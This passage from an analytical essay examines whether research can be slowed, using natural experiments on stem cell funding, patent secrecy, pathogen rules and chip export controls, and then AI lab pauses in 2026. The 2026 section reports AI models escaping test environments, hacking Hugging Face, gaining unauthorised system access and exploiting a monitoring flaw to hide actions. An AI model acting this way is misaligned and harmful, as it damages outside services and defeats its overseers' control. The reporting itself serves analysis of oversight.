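The estimated shortfall also depends on the choice of twin. When the economists used papers that had appeared next to the core papers in the same journals, the shortfall was 46 per cent in 2002–2003 and 23 per cent in 2004–2007. When they used research on adult and animal stem cells, it was 36 per cent in the first period and nothing in the second. They distrust this last comparison because researchers could easily switch from human embryos to mice. But such switching would have raised American output in the twin field and made the shortfall look larger, as in the invented example, and this estimate is smaller. Perhaps the dispute discouraged American stem cell research in general, or other countries were gaining in the whole area anyway. The initial drop appears in all three comparisons,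 so it probably happened, but its size is uncertain.

Much of the recovery came from researchers who could do without federal money. The average shortfall was about 33 per cent at the top 25 American universities and 46 per cent at other institutions in the country, and the top universities recovered almost completely after 2003. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million for it from donors within two years. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell behind in 2001 but not afterwards. State grants cannot explain the start of the recovery, since New Jersey, the first state to pay for research projects, did so only in December 2005.

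One limit of the study is that it measures the effect of giving a field less than the generous support it expected, rather than the effect of cutting existing support. The 2001 rule opened federal money for this research for the first time, since the previous administration had invited applications but never made a grant. By 2005 the government was spending about $24 million a year on it. The rule was a restriction only compared with what scientists had hoped for in 2000.

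A more serious limit is that the design compares the United States with other countries, so it cannot show that research slowed worldwide. Leakage of research to other countries reduces the worldwide delay but increases this kind of estimate. Suppose that American and foreign researchers would each have published 150 papers without the rule, but 30 of the American papers were written abroad because of it. The Americans then publish 120 and the others 180. The study would report an American shortfall of 33 per cent, because 120 is a third less than 180, although American output is only 20 per cent lower than it would have been and the world still publishes 300 papers.

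Furman and colleagues report a separate figure for worldwide stem cell research relative to RNA interference, but it cannot show whether the rule delayed anything. Stem cell research was 8 per cent higher in 2002–2007 than the comparison implied, with a margin of error from about 44 per cent lower to more than twice as high. Judging by their equation, the figure also seems to cover only research outside the United States.

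### Where the stem cell work went

Three years later, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) concluded in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* that the rule had no significant effect on the total amount of American research. They counted papers on human embryonic stem cells instead of citations to a core set. Of the 1,847 papers published up to 2010, 34 per cent had American authors. The American share was also 34 per cent in RNA interference, and 29 per cent in other stem cell research since 1999.

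The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells appeared in the five years after Thomson's discovery, so the years of the largest shortfall contribute little to a total that runs to 2010. Vakili and colleagues also acknowledge an early lag. Their comparison of shares is limited because the field was so new that there was little research before the rule to compare with. Equal shares show that Americans did as well in stem cells as in RNA interference, but Americans pioneered the stem cell work and might have done better in it without the rule.

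The later study provides more detail on leakage. Nearly 30 per cent of American papers on these cells had foreign co-authors. American researchers worked with partners in countries with permissive rules 3.9 times as often as with partners in restrictive ones. In the comparison fields, the ratio was 1.5. Scientists in China, India and Brazil told an interviewer that American reluctance gave them a chance to make their mark. If they expanded their work for that reason, the American rule led to new research abroad as well as moving some existing research there.

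Countries that banned or tightly limited the research itself fell much further behind. Germany, Japan, France and the other restrictive countries produced 11 per cent of the papers on human embryonic stem cells, compared with 28 per cent of those on other stem cells and 25 per cent of those on RNA interference. This suggests that a law against the work slows it more than a limit on one source of money. The evidence is weaker than for the American rule, because these laws took effect at different times and may partly reflect what local scientists were willing to do anyway.

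Totals can also hide an effect on the task that a rule targets. The 2001 rule mainly targeted the extraction of new cell lines, which accounted for less than a tenth of the papers. According to Vakili and colleagues, an earlier study by Moon and Cho found that American performance in this task was about 6 per cent lower than in the field overall, while permissive countries did more of it. The American loss was small even in this task, and other countries apparently made up at least some of it.

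### California and the synthetic control

In 2004 California responded to the federal limits by allocating $3 billion over ten years to stem cell research. No other state is a convincing comparison for California, which has an unusually large number of research universities and biotechnology companies. In such cases analysts can use synthetic control, a method that compares the place of interest with a weighted average of several others. They choose weights that make the average match the place of interest before the policy, and keep the same weights afterwards.

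In another invented example, the state of interest publishes 60, 70 and 80 papers in the three years before a new policy:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | After the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of interest | 60 | 70 | 80 | 120 |
| State A | 40 | 50 | 60 | 75 |
| State B | 100 | 110 | 120 | 150 |
| Two-thirds of A plus one-third of B | 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 |

An average of two-thirds A and one-third B matches the state of interest exactly in all three years, although neither resembles it alone. After the policy, the average is 100 papers and the real state publishes 120, so the estimated effect is a 20 per cent increase. To find out whether a gap of this size could be due to chance, the analyst repeats the exercise for states that had no such policy. If many of them also differ by 20 per cent from their own weighted averages, the result is weak evidence that the policy had an effect.

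Joe Staudt and a co-author applied the method to California in *The Effect of Targeted Increases in Science Funding*. They estimate that the state produced 20 per cent more papers related to stem cells than its synthetic twin, with little change in average quality. This is good evidence that money from another source can raise output in a field where a government has limited its own support.

It is harder to say how much of the federal gap California filled, because the count includes all stem cell research, much of which the federal rule never restricted. California may also have attracted scientists from other states, which would lower output in the synthetic twin and exaggerate the gain for the country as a whole. Still, California's programme averaged $300 million a year, while the federal government spent about $88 million on human embryonic stem cells in 2008. Not all of California's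 money went to embryonic cells, but a restriction that provokes a response this large could increase total funding for a line of research.

### Secret patents

The stem cell rule limited money and materials, while the American government restricted information during the Second World War. From July 1940 the patent office could order inventors to keep their applications secret, and it stopped examining those applications until it lifted the order. Inventors could not appeal, and from 1941 those who disobeyed could go to prison. The office issued about 11,200 orders, covering radar, synthetic rubber and many other technologies. On 30 November 1945 it lifted nearly all the orders still in force.

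Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this mass release to study how secrecy affected later invention. Officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy, so a simple comparison of citations could wrongly suggest that secrecy helps ideas spread. Secret patents eventually received about 2.6 more citations than other patents of the same type and year, on an average of 4.6.

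Gross compared inventions kept secret for a long time with inventions kept secret only briefly. Secret applications filed in 1940 or 1941 could stay secret for years, and on average they waited about two and a half years longer for a patent than similar open applications. By 1945 the extra wait had disappeared. If secrecy holds back follow-on invention, secret patents filed early in the war should have led to less of it, relative to open patents of the same type and year, than secret patents filed near the war's end.

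This was true of inventors who had no contract with the government's wartime research office. Relative to comparable open patents, their secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to be cited than those from 1940, and they received roughly 1.65 times as many citations. Contractors' patents showed no such effect, perhaps because contractors could ask permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers.

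Two further checks make it more likely that secrecy was responsible. Gross found no similar pattern in patents that officials considered for secrecy but left open. And, as expected, longer secrecy did not reduce inventors' citations of their own earlier patents, since they already knew about that work.

The loss of follow-on invention seems to have been temporary. Patents kept secret for less time were more likely to be cited by inventions from three or four years later, but the difference then faded. Gross takes this to mean that a generation of follow-on inventions was missing, but that the ideas were not permanently forgotten. This refines Sandberg's point that secrecy orders reduced later invention even after they were lifted.

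The effect on firms lasted much longer, until at least 1960. Companies that received many secrecy orders in a technical area were more likely to stop patenting there. The effect was concentrated among small firms and those without wartime research contracts. These firms may have moved their research elsewhere or just stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks they more likely did less research in the area, because large firms would have reacted more strongly if firms had only changed how they protected inventions.

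Secrecy also kept products off the market, at least at one company. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical manufacturer Du Pont for new technical terms from wartime patents. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogues, but almost none of those from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 there was no significant difference between the two groups. Another company might have sold something equivalent in the meantime, so customers did not necessarily have to wait.

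The orders seem to have kept the information secret. Words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents did not become noticeably more common in other patents and in books until 1945. This fits von Neumann's estimate that secrecy lasts perhaps half a decade, but it can't show whether his upper limit is right, because the government itself lifted most of the orders within about five years.

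The study compares American patents with one another, and the citation record starts only in 1947. The orders were meant to delay German and Japanese engineers in reaching the same capabilities, but the study doesn't show whether that happened. The delay of two and a half years was in granting patents, and it doesn't measure any delay in technology.

### Rules for dangerous pathogens

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an American with ties to a white supremacist group, used a false letterhead to open an account with a supplier of microbes and ordered plague bacteria by telephone. No law then prevented him from acquiring them. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) describes the controls that followed. From 1997, laboratories had to register before they sent or received certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, which American law calls select agents. After letters containing anthrax killed five people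 in 2001, two new laws extended the controls to possession and barred certain people from handling the agents.

The new laws did not reduce the amount of published research. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, studied papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus, and used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium which the laws did not restrict, as a control. The numbers of papers, authors and newcomers to the field all rose overall after 2002. Work did not become concentrated in a few institutions, though some had expected it to. Americans and foreigners wrote more papers together on Ebola, but fewer on anthrax research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. The rate at which authors left rose in the restricted fields but not in the control field.

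The most striking change was in papers per million dollars of American research funding. The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* reports that for anthrax the number fell from 17 to 3. Morse gives the corresponding figures for the other two organisms:

| | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Change | Change relative to the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | −82% | −73% |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | −57% | −34% |
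| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | −35% | – |

The last column gives the difference-in-differences estimate as a percentage. For anthrax, 3/17 divided by 17/26 is 0.27, a fall of 73 per cent relative to the trend in the control.

Not all of this can be attributed to the rules, as Morse also warns. The anthrax letters led to a surge of money for defence against biological weapons as well as to the new laws, and each extra dollar usually buys less research than the last. Suppose that funding for anthrax research rose fivefold and that the effort elasticity was 0.2, the average that Sequeira and Neves found in the literature. Output would then rise by only 38 per cent, and papers per dollar would fall by 72 per cent, even without new rules. New laboratories also take years to produce papers.

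The control bacterium cannot solve this problem, because it had neither the new rules nor the same surge in funding. A better control would be a pathogen that received the extra money but was not subject to the rules. Without one, it is reasonable to believe that security checks added to the cost of the work, but there is no good estimate of how much. In any case, the rules slowed anthrax and Ebola research overall less than the new money sped it up.

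### Export controls on chips

In October 2022 the United States made a much larger attempt to slow another country's progress when it restricted exports to China of leading chips for artificial intelligence and the equipment for making them. It is hard to estimate how many months or years this delayed China, because the controls lack several features that a good natural experiment needs.

The October 2022 US controls on chip exports to China were only partly a surprise. The United States had already restricted supplies to the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei in 2019 and to the chipmaker SMIC in 2020, so other companies in China had reason to build up stocks, and the Chinese government had reason to subsidise domestic suppliers. The controls also did not take full effect on a single date. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sold versions of its chips in China that complied with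 the 2022 limits until the United States tightened those limits a year later, and further changes followed. An analyst who compares the years before and after October 2022 will therefore count a period of weak controls as one of strong controls.

The main thing missing is a comparable country unaffected by the controls. A synthetic China would be a weighted average of other countries, so it could not be larger than the largest of them. The only other country with an AI industry on China's scale is the United States, which is unsuitable because it imposed the controls and its own companies could buy chips that would otherwise have gone to China. The same problem affects comparisons between the best American and Chinese systems. The gap between them depends on American progress as well as Chinese, and on how much Chinese developers can copy, as in Gan's model of a leader and a follower.

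Comparisons within China are only a little better. One could compare research that needs many advanced chips with research that needs few, but a shortage would encourage researchers to switch to the second kind. They might then find algorithms that need less computing power, which would also help the research that needs many chips. So the comparison could show a large shortfall in that research even if China's overall progress hardly slowed.

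The effect of the chip controls on recorded trade is easier to estimate than their effect on China's AI progress. An analyst could compare Chinese imports of chips just above the performance limit with imports of chips just below it, before and after each rule change. This would give a fair estimate, but it would miss smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Converting the result into lost AI progress would also require an effort elasticity for computing power. Any estimate of how many months China lost therefore depends heavily on a model or forecast of what China would have done without the controls.

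### From a national shortfall to a worldwide delay

The stem cell figures allow a rough calculation of how much delay was possible. The yearly shortfalls from 2001 to 2007 add up to about 2.8 years of American work. If Americans would otherwise have done 34 per cent of the world's research, as they did in RNA interference, the world lost 2.8 × 0.34, or just under one year of worldwide work. This assumes that progress is proportional to the number of papers and that nobody elsewhere took up the lost work. If others took up half of it, the loss was under six months, and it could have been zero.

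The one-year estimate is probably too high for this rule, because leakage would both inflate the measured shortfall and reduce the actual delay. It could be too low if the rule held back a few exceptionally important laboratories. Measuring the worldwide delay properly would require a restriction that took effect in all the leading countries at once, and a similar field that none of them restricted.

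| Brake or response | Outcome measured | Size | Duration | Leakage observed | Worldwide delay identified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US stem cell funding rule (Furman and colleagues) | American citations to core papers, relative to foreign ones | 35–40% shortfall | Deepest in 2001–2003; much smaller by 2007 | To private donors and foreign partners | No |
| The same rule (Vakili and colleagues) | American share of papers | No significant overall effect | Brief lag in the early 2000s | To some US states and permissive countries | No |
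| California's stem cell funding, a response to the rule (*The Effect of Targeted Increases in Science Funding*) | Papers related to stem cells | 20% more than the synthetic twin | Ten-year programme from 2004 | The programme itself replaced some federal support | No |
| Patent secrecy (Gross) | Later citations of secret patents | 1945 patents nearly 15% more likely to be cited than 1940 patents, relative to open ones | Follow-on gap of a few years; firms stayed away until at least 1960 | Firms moved to other technical areas | No |
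| US select-agent rules (Dias and colleagues) | Papers per million dollars | Down 73% for anthrax and 34% for Ebola, relative to the control; partly due to extra funding | Still present in the data after 2002 | Some foreign partnerships grew and others shrank | No; total output rose |
| US chip export controls | Chinese chip imports or AI progress | No reliable size from this method, for lack of a twin | In force since 2022, with repeated changes | Smuggling and rented computing would escape trade data | No |

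## Using a pause as a test

Nobody designed those restrictions as tests, so economists had to look for a comparison field afterwards. People planning a pause can choose one beforehand. They can also write down what they expect would happen without the pause, so that nobody can adjust that prediction later to suit the result.

### What to settle beforehand

Once the organisers have defined a capability that an outsider could check, they ask people with no stake in the pause to forecast, with a margin of error, how fast that capability would advance without the pause. The forecasters do the same for a comparison field that displaced researchers are unlikely to move into.

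To detect whether paused work moves elsewhere, the organisers list the laboratories that could take it up, including foreign and private ones, and begin counting their staff, equipment and papers well before the pause. If they begin later, they cannot tell displaced work from growth that was already under way.

The organisers also fix the end date in advance. If they could stop whenever they liked, they might stop when the figures looked favourable or when the participants lost patience, and the length of the pause would then depend on its results. In practice, dates slip. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day halt to experiments that made H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between mammals, but the halt lasted a year.

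Measurement has to continue after the release, to catch any rebound. In an invented example, two fields each have a performance score of 100, and forecasters expect both to gain 20 points a year. The organisers pause one field for a year:

| | Forecast for both fields | Paused field | Comparison field |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the pause | 120 | 105 | 115 |
| One year after release | 140 | 130 | 135 |

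At the end of the pause, the paused field is 15 points below its forecast and the comparison field is 5 below. The forecasters were probably a little too optimistic about both fields, so the pause accounts for a loss of 10 points, or six months of normal progress. A year later the difference has shrunk to 5 points, or three months. If the organisers had stopped measuring when the pause ended, they would have reported twice that delay. The three-month estimate is also provisional, because the field may still be catching up.

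### How large an effect has to be

A loss of 10 points may mean little if the scores would have differed by about that much anyway. Statisticians measure this variation with the standard error, which is roughly how far chance typically moves an estimate from the true value. The power of a trial is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size.

By the usual convention, an analyst reports an effect only if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If there is no real effect, this produces a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. But if the true effect is exactly 1.96 standard errors, chance will push the estimate below the threshold half of the time, so the power is only 50 per cent. For 80 per cent power, the true effect has to be larger by another 0.84 standard errors:

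smallest detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

In the invented example, if the standard error were 3 points, the organisers could detect a loss of 8.4 points or more, so they would probably notice the loss of 10. If it were 4 points, they could reliably detect only losses of 11.2 points or more.

Counts of papers are often too small to reveal the effect of a pause. Suppose that two fields each publish 100 papers in the year before a pause and would publish another 100 in the year of the pause. If papers appear independently and at random, the standard error of the difference-in-differences estimate, measured in logarithms, is the square root of 4/100, or 0.2. The smallest detectable effect is 0.56, a fall of 43 per cent. If each count were 1,000, it would be a fall of 16 per cent. Real counts vary more than they would at random because laboratories publish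 in bursts, so the organisers would need even more papers.

### Two pauses in biology

In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different sources. The first kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The letter asked researchers only to think carefully before putting other animal DNA into bacteria, and most of biology was unaffected.

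Berg later recalled that all researchers had observed the moratorium. This is a participant's recollection rather than the result of an inspection, but it is plausible because few laboratories could do the work and their members knew one another. Stanley Cohen, also at Stanford, supplied a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that copies itself in bacteria) that many of them wanted, and he had asked recipients not to use it for some of the riskier experiments. The moratorium ended after about seven months, when a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with safety rules. The rules still prohibited some experiments and, for several years, restricted others to costly, tightly sealed laboratories.

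Grace includes the recombinant DNA moratorium among her examples of people slowing a valuable technology for the sake of caution. Researchers certainly stopped some experiments, but it is much less clear that they reached any capability later than they would have without the moratorium. Nobody seems to have recorded a forecast of when they would reach one, and it would have been little more than a guess, since scientists had first copied recombinant DNA in bacteria only the year before the moratorium. Scientists used bacteria to make human insulin in 1978, and without the moratorium they might have done so in 1977, or no earlier than they did.

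The experiments that researchers were free to continue would have been a poor comparison group. The same few laboratories did both kinds of work, so the comparison would have counted displaced work twice, as in the earlier example of two fields. New rules also took effect as soon as the moratorium ended, so nobody could have observed a rebound unaffected by them.

The second biological pause was longer and was backed by a funder, the US government. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the government stopped new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause covered experiments likely to make these viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. The government asked researchers who already had federal money for such work to stop voluntarily.

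When the pause ended in December 2017, Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health, said it had halted 21 projects. The agency had exempted ten of them during the pause, five on influenza and five on MERS, which left 11 on hold. Private and foreign funders could still pay for similar work. The government used the time to commission a long study of the research's risks and benefits and to write a new review process. It had set no end date for the pause and did not set out to measure how much it slowed the research.

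Even a careful measurement might have missed the pause's effect. Suppose, for illustration, that there were 30 such projects in the world, each producing two papers a year, and a comparison field of the same size. Each field would produce 180 papers in the three years before the pause and, if nothing changed, another 180 in the three years during it. The smallest detectable fall would be 34 per cent. Stopping 11 of the 30 projects would remove 37 per cent of the work, so the trial would have just enough power if no other laboratories took up that work. If they took up half of it, the fall would be 18 per cent, and an analyst would detect it only about a quarter of the time.

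Both pauses are good evidence that scientists will put off experiments when respected colleagues or a major funder ask them to. The second also shows that a funder can keep some work on hold for three years, though the exceptions make it less impressive.

### The 2023 letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter that asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, but no leading company announced that it would comply.

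Google said in May that it was training a new model, Gemini. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company in July. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. That could look like compliance, although Altman did not present it as a response to the letter. Measuring compliance therefore requires knowing what each laboratory had planned before the request.

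The letter's threshold would also have made a poor test. Developers cannot be certain how powerful a system will be until they have trained it, so two honest companies could disagree about whether the pause covered a planned run. A limit on the computing power used in training would have been easier to check, though it would have missed improvements in algorithms. No pause followed, so there was nothing to measure, but the episode suggests that companies are unlikely to stop because outsiders ask them to.

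### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards a model for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. It announced the two-week pause in August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

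Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also stopped some of its work that summer after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). OpenAI paused again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). That pause lasted 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

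The longest of these pauses was still in force in December 2026. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pre-training its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pre-training is the most expensive stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large amount of data. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues, and that Amodei expects it to make up some of the delay but by no means all.

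| Pause | What stopped | What continued | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run for longer | Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and product work | In stages; some small experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, internal ones; higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks | Other training | Most of the paused training had resumed by 31 August |
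| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, for 11 days | Security tests in which AI agents tried to break out | Training resumed on 1 October |
| Anthropic, from November | Pre-training of its next leading model, for at least six weeks | Smaller-scale research | Due to last until January or later |

All four were safety measures, and none was a test of whether slowing works. The companies wanted time to repair their defences or to meet a higher standard. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, Amodei said that no incident had caused the November delay and that Anthropic had chosen it to hold itself to a stricter safety standard. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he called the company's voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. But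 they are trials of a company policy, with no comparison group and no published forecast of what the next model would otherwise have been able to do by a given date.

Most of what the companies measured concerned safety. In September OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its own research environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet. Anthropic had frozen all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month in April, months before the summer incidents, and found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments. These are sensible ways to judge a safety pause. As for whether research slowed, OpenAI wrote in August that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not quantify the delays.

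Each company also imposed the pause on itself, so compliance meant only that its staff followed instructions. Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company, which means putting safety before speed when the two conflict, from pacing across the field, which needs coordination and verification. Every pause in the table is an example of pacing within a company. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI was pausing some work but neither company was stopping.

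Outsiders could not follow the pauses as they happened. When OpenAI announced its two-week pause, Anthropic maintained that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might make one necessary. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had slowed parts of its own work (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, so a rival that relied on public statements would have learned three weeks late that the pause was over.

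The timing makes it even harder to use these pauses as natural experiments. Both companies cut back in the summer, at about the same time and for similar reasons, so neither can serve as a comparison for the other. If one had paused in July and the other in November, an analyst could at least have compared them.

Some of the lasting changes may slow research more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers. Research won't necessarily slow by the same proportion, because the company uses much of its computing for other things. But even a permanent 4 per cent cut in the pace of research would set it back by about two weeks every year, whereas a two-week pause does so only once.

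### Two weeks on a capability index

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score for each AI model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimated that the best score was rising by about 15 points a year. If all work everywhere stopped for two weeks and none of it was made up afterwards, the loss would be

15 × 14 / 365 = 0.58, or about 0.6 points

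That is the most progress a two-week pause could prevent. OpenAI's pause prevented less, since much of its research continued and its rivals kept working. Epoch's revisions to its index are nearly as large. It gave OpenAI's o1 model 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in a later one, though the model had not changed.

The standard error of a real test would be larger than such a revision, because it would also include errors in the forecast. The table shows what different standard errors would mean for a complete worldwide stop:

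| Standard error | Smallest detectable loss | Length of complete stop needed | Chance of detecting a two-week stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 points | 1.1 points | 4 weeks | 30% |
| 1 point | 2.8 points | 10 weeks | 9% |
| 2 points | 5.6 points | 19 weeks | 6% |

With a standard error of 1 point, an analyst would detect a complete two-week stop only 9 per cent of the time, barely above the 5 per cent rate of false alarms. Finding "no significant slowdown" would therefore be almost no evidence that pauses fail. A significant result would also mislead. An estimate has to reach 1.96 points to count as significant, so any significant loss would be at least three times the true one and would give advocates of pausing a badly inflated figure.

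The best score also changes only when a company releases a better model, and companies move release dates for many reasons, including marketing and chip shortages. If a model comes out two weeks late, nobody outside the company can tell whether the pause caused the delay.

Lengthening the pause helps, but less than the table implies, because forecasts are less accurate over longer periods. Suppose that the standard error is 2 points for a forecast one year ahead, and that it grows with the square root of time, as it would if random errors accumulated. A complete stop would then become detectable after about seven weeks. The net cut of 12 per cent in the earlier example would reduce progress by 1.8 points a year if the effort elasticity is one, and would take almost ten years to detect reliably. If errors grow this way, halving the strength of a brake quadruples the length of the trial needed.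 This is a serious problem, because a realistic brake is much more likely to resemble a 12 per cent cut than a complete stop.

Repeating the pause is another way to gain statistical power. With a standard error of 1 point for each pause, it would take about 24 two-week pauses to detect an average loss of 0.6 points. The pauses would have to be independent, but researchers who had been through three would surely plan around the fourth. So many pauses would also be a lot to ask of the people affected, whose consent is a separate matter.

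A rule that applies to every new model would supply repeated observations without a special trial. La Nación reports that Anthropic has adopted an experimental waiting period of 14 days before it uses a new model for research on the capabilities of the next one. If the company trained four such models a year, 24 observations would take six years. But researchers can keep using older models while they wait, so each wait delays research less than a complete stop would, and six years would probably not be enough. Amodei wants a legally required waiting period of 60 to 90 days, according to Diario TI. The effect of a longer wait would be easier to detect, but researchers could still use older models.

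A short pause is a much better test of whether research inputs changed than of whether progress slowed. If a company stops a training run, the computing power used for it falls to zero within hours, and an inspector with access to the records could see this without statistical analysis. A two-week pause can therefore show that people are able and willing to stop, but not that stopping slowed progress.

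### Rehearsing a longer stop

A sceptic will argue that people keep to a short pause because it is short. During a two-week pause, staff can repair security systems that needed work anyway, customers notice little, and rivals have no time to catch up. After six months, staff may leave and investors may object. The company can also choose a time when it has little to lose by stopping.

A developer's willingness to delay one model does not imply that it would stop for long. OpenAI and Anthropic both used their pauses for work they considered urgent. In April Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features, so it evidently had plenty of useful work for people whose usual projects had stopped. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that developers should slow down, but calls stopping or pausing AI development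 "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of the danger that authoritarian states would build AI first. A six-week delay does little to test that fear.

The gain-of-function pause is the best real-world evidence that research can be slowed, because it lasted three years. But the government could impose it because it funded the research, and it let almost half of the halted projects continue. A similar pause would not stop companies that pay for their own research unless a law or an agreement required it.

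A short pause lets people practise routines that a long one would depend on. Someone has to decide which work the pause covers. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI examined each type of work to decide whether it could safely resume, and some of it needed changes first. Someone also has to decide when the pause is over. Anthropic set criteria that its reassigned teams had to meet before returning to their earlier projects. Two companies that tried to write such rules together would soon discover where they disagreed, and they could do this in a pause of a few weeks.

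Monitoring is the most useful thing to rehearse, because the result is a number. During a short pause, an independent body could arrange for participants to start a few small, harmless training runs in secret and see whether the inspectors find them. If the inspectors find 12 of 20 within a month, the chance of detection is 60 per cent a month. In Gan's model of a pause between two countries, that corresponds to a monitoring intensity of −ln(0.4), or about 0.92 findings a month. Gan assumed the values for the cost and intensity of monitoring, so a rehearsal could replace a guess with a measurement. Real cheats would try harder to hide than volunteers, so 0.92 would be an upper estimate.

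The research groups METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026 and found a flaw that AI agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. The review covered the monitoring of AI agents rather than companies, but it suggests that outsiders need to test monitoring systems.

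Perfect compliance with a pause would be weaker evidence than it looks, because so few organisations do this kind of work. If inspectors find that all ten participating laboratories complied, the true rate of cheating could be as high as 26 per cent, since at that rate all ten would comply about one time in twenty. With two laboratories, it could be as high as 78 per cent. Both limits would be higher if inspectors might have missed violations.

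The reply therefore answers only part of the objection, because a rehearsal can show whether a pause is workable but gives little evidence of whether the participants would keep to one that threatened their business or their security. The organisers could learn something about that by lengthening the pause in steps, say from two weeks to six and then twelve, and asking each participant beforehand which conditions would make it withdraw. The length at which participants start to refuse would be useful to know even if nobody could detect a change in the rate of progress.

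## How much each kind of evidence should change one's mind

A short pause, a natural experiment and a search for points of control each answer a different part of the question. To combine them, it helps to split the claim that a research direction has a tractable brake into five smaller claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | What that evidence leaves open |
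|---|---|---|
| Somebody can apply the brake | A search for points of control; a short pause; past cases of restraint | Whether those people would act if it cost them a lot |
| The work then falls | Natural experiments; records of staff, money and equipment | Whether the lost work was important |
| Others do not replace it | Worldwide counts that began before the brake | Secret work and new methods |
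| The capability arrives later | A milestone forecast made in advance; models of progress | Whether the forecast or the assumed elasticity was right |
| The delay lasts long enough to be useful | Measurement after release; long historical cases | How much time people need |

Each claim matters only if the ones above it are true, so each probability should assume that they are. Suppose somebody thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a government can apply a particular brake. If it does, the chance that the work falls is 90 per cent, and so on down the table with 70, 80 and 75 per cent. The chance that the brake achieves a useful delay is then

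0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.30

Each step is likely to hold, but the attempt to slow the research will probably fail because it depends on all of them. The least certain step is that nobody will replace the lost work (leakage), so it is the most useful to investigate. If that step became certain, the overall chance of success would rise to 43 per cent.

Multiplying a long chain of probabilities can also mislead. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiply ten conditional probabilities, ranging from 16 to 95 per cent, and get a 0.4 per cent chance that by 2043 AI will do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They admit that any such product is "almost fated to produce low odds", and they name two errors to avoid. One is to overlook parallel routes. If two independent brakes each had a 30 per cent chance of working, the chance that at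 least one worked would be 51 per cent. The other is to estimate a step's probability without assuming that the earlier steps succeeded. For example, a government strong enough to cut its own research sharply may also be able to persuade its allies to do the same, so leakage may be lower when the earlier steps succeed.

### Updating on an observation

Bayes' rule shows how far an observation should move a probability. It multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The numbers in the following example are illustrative, not measured.

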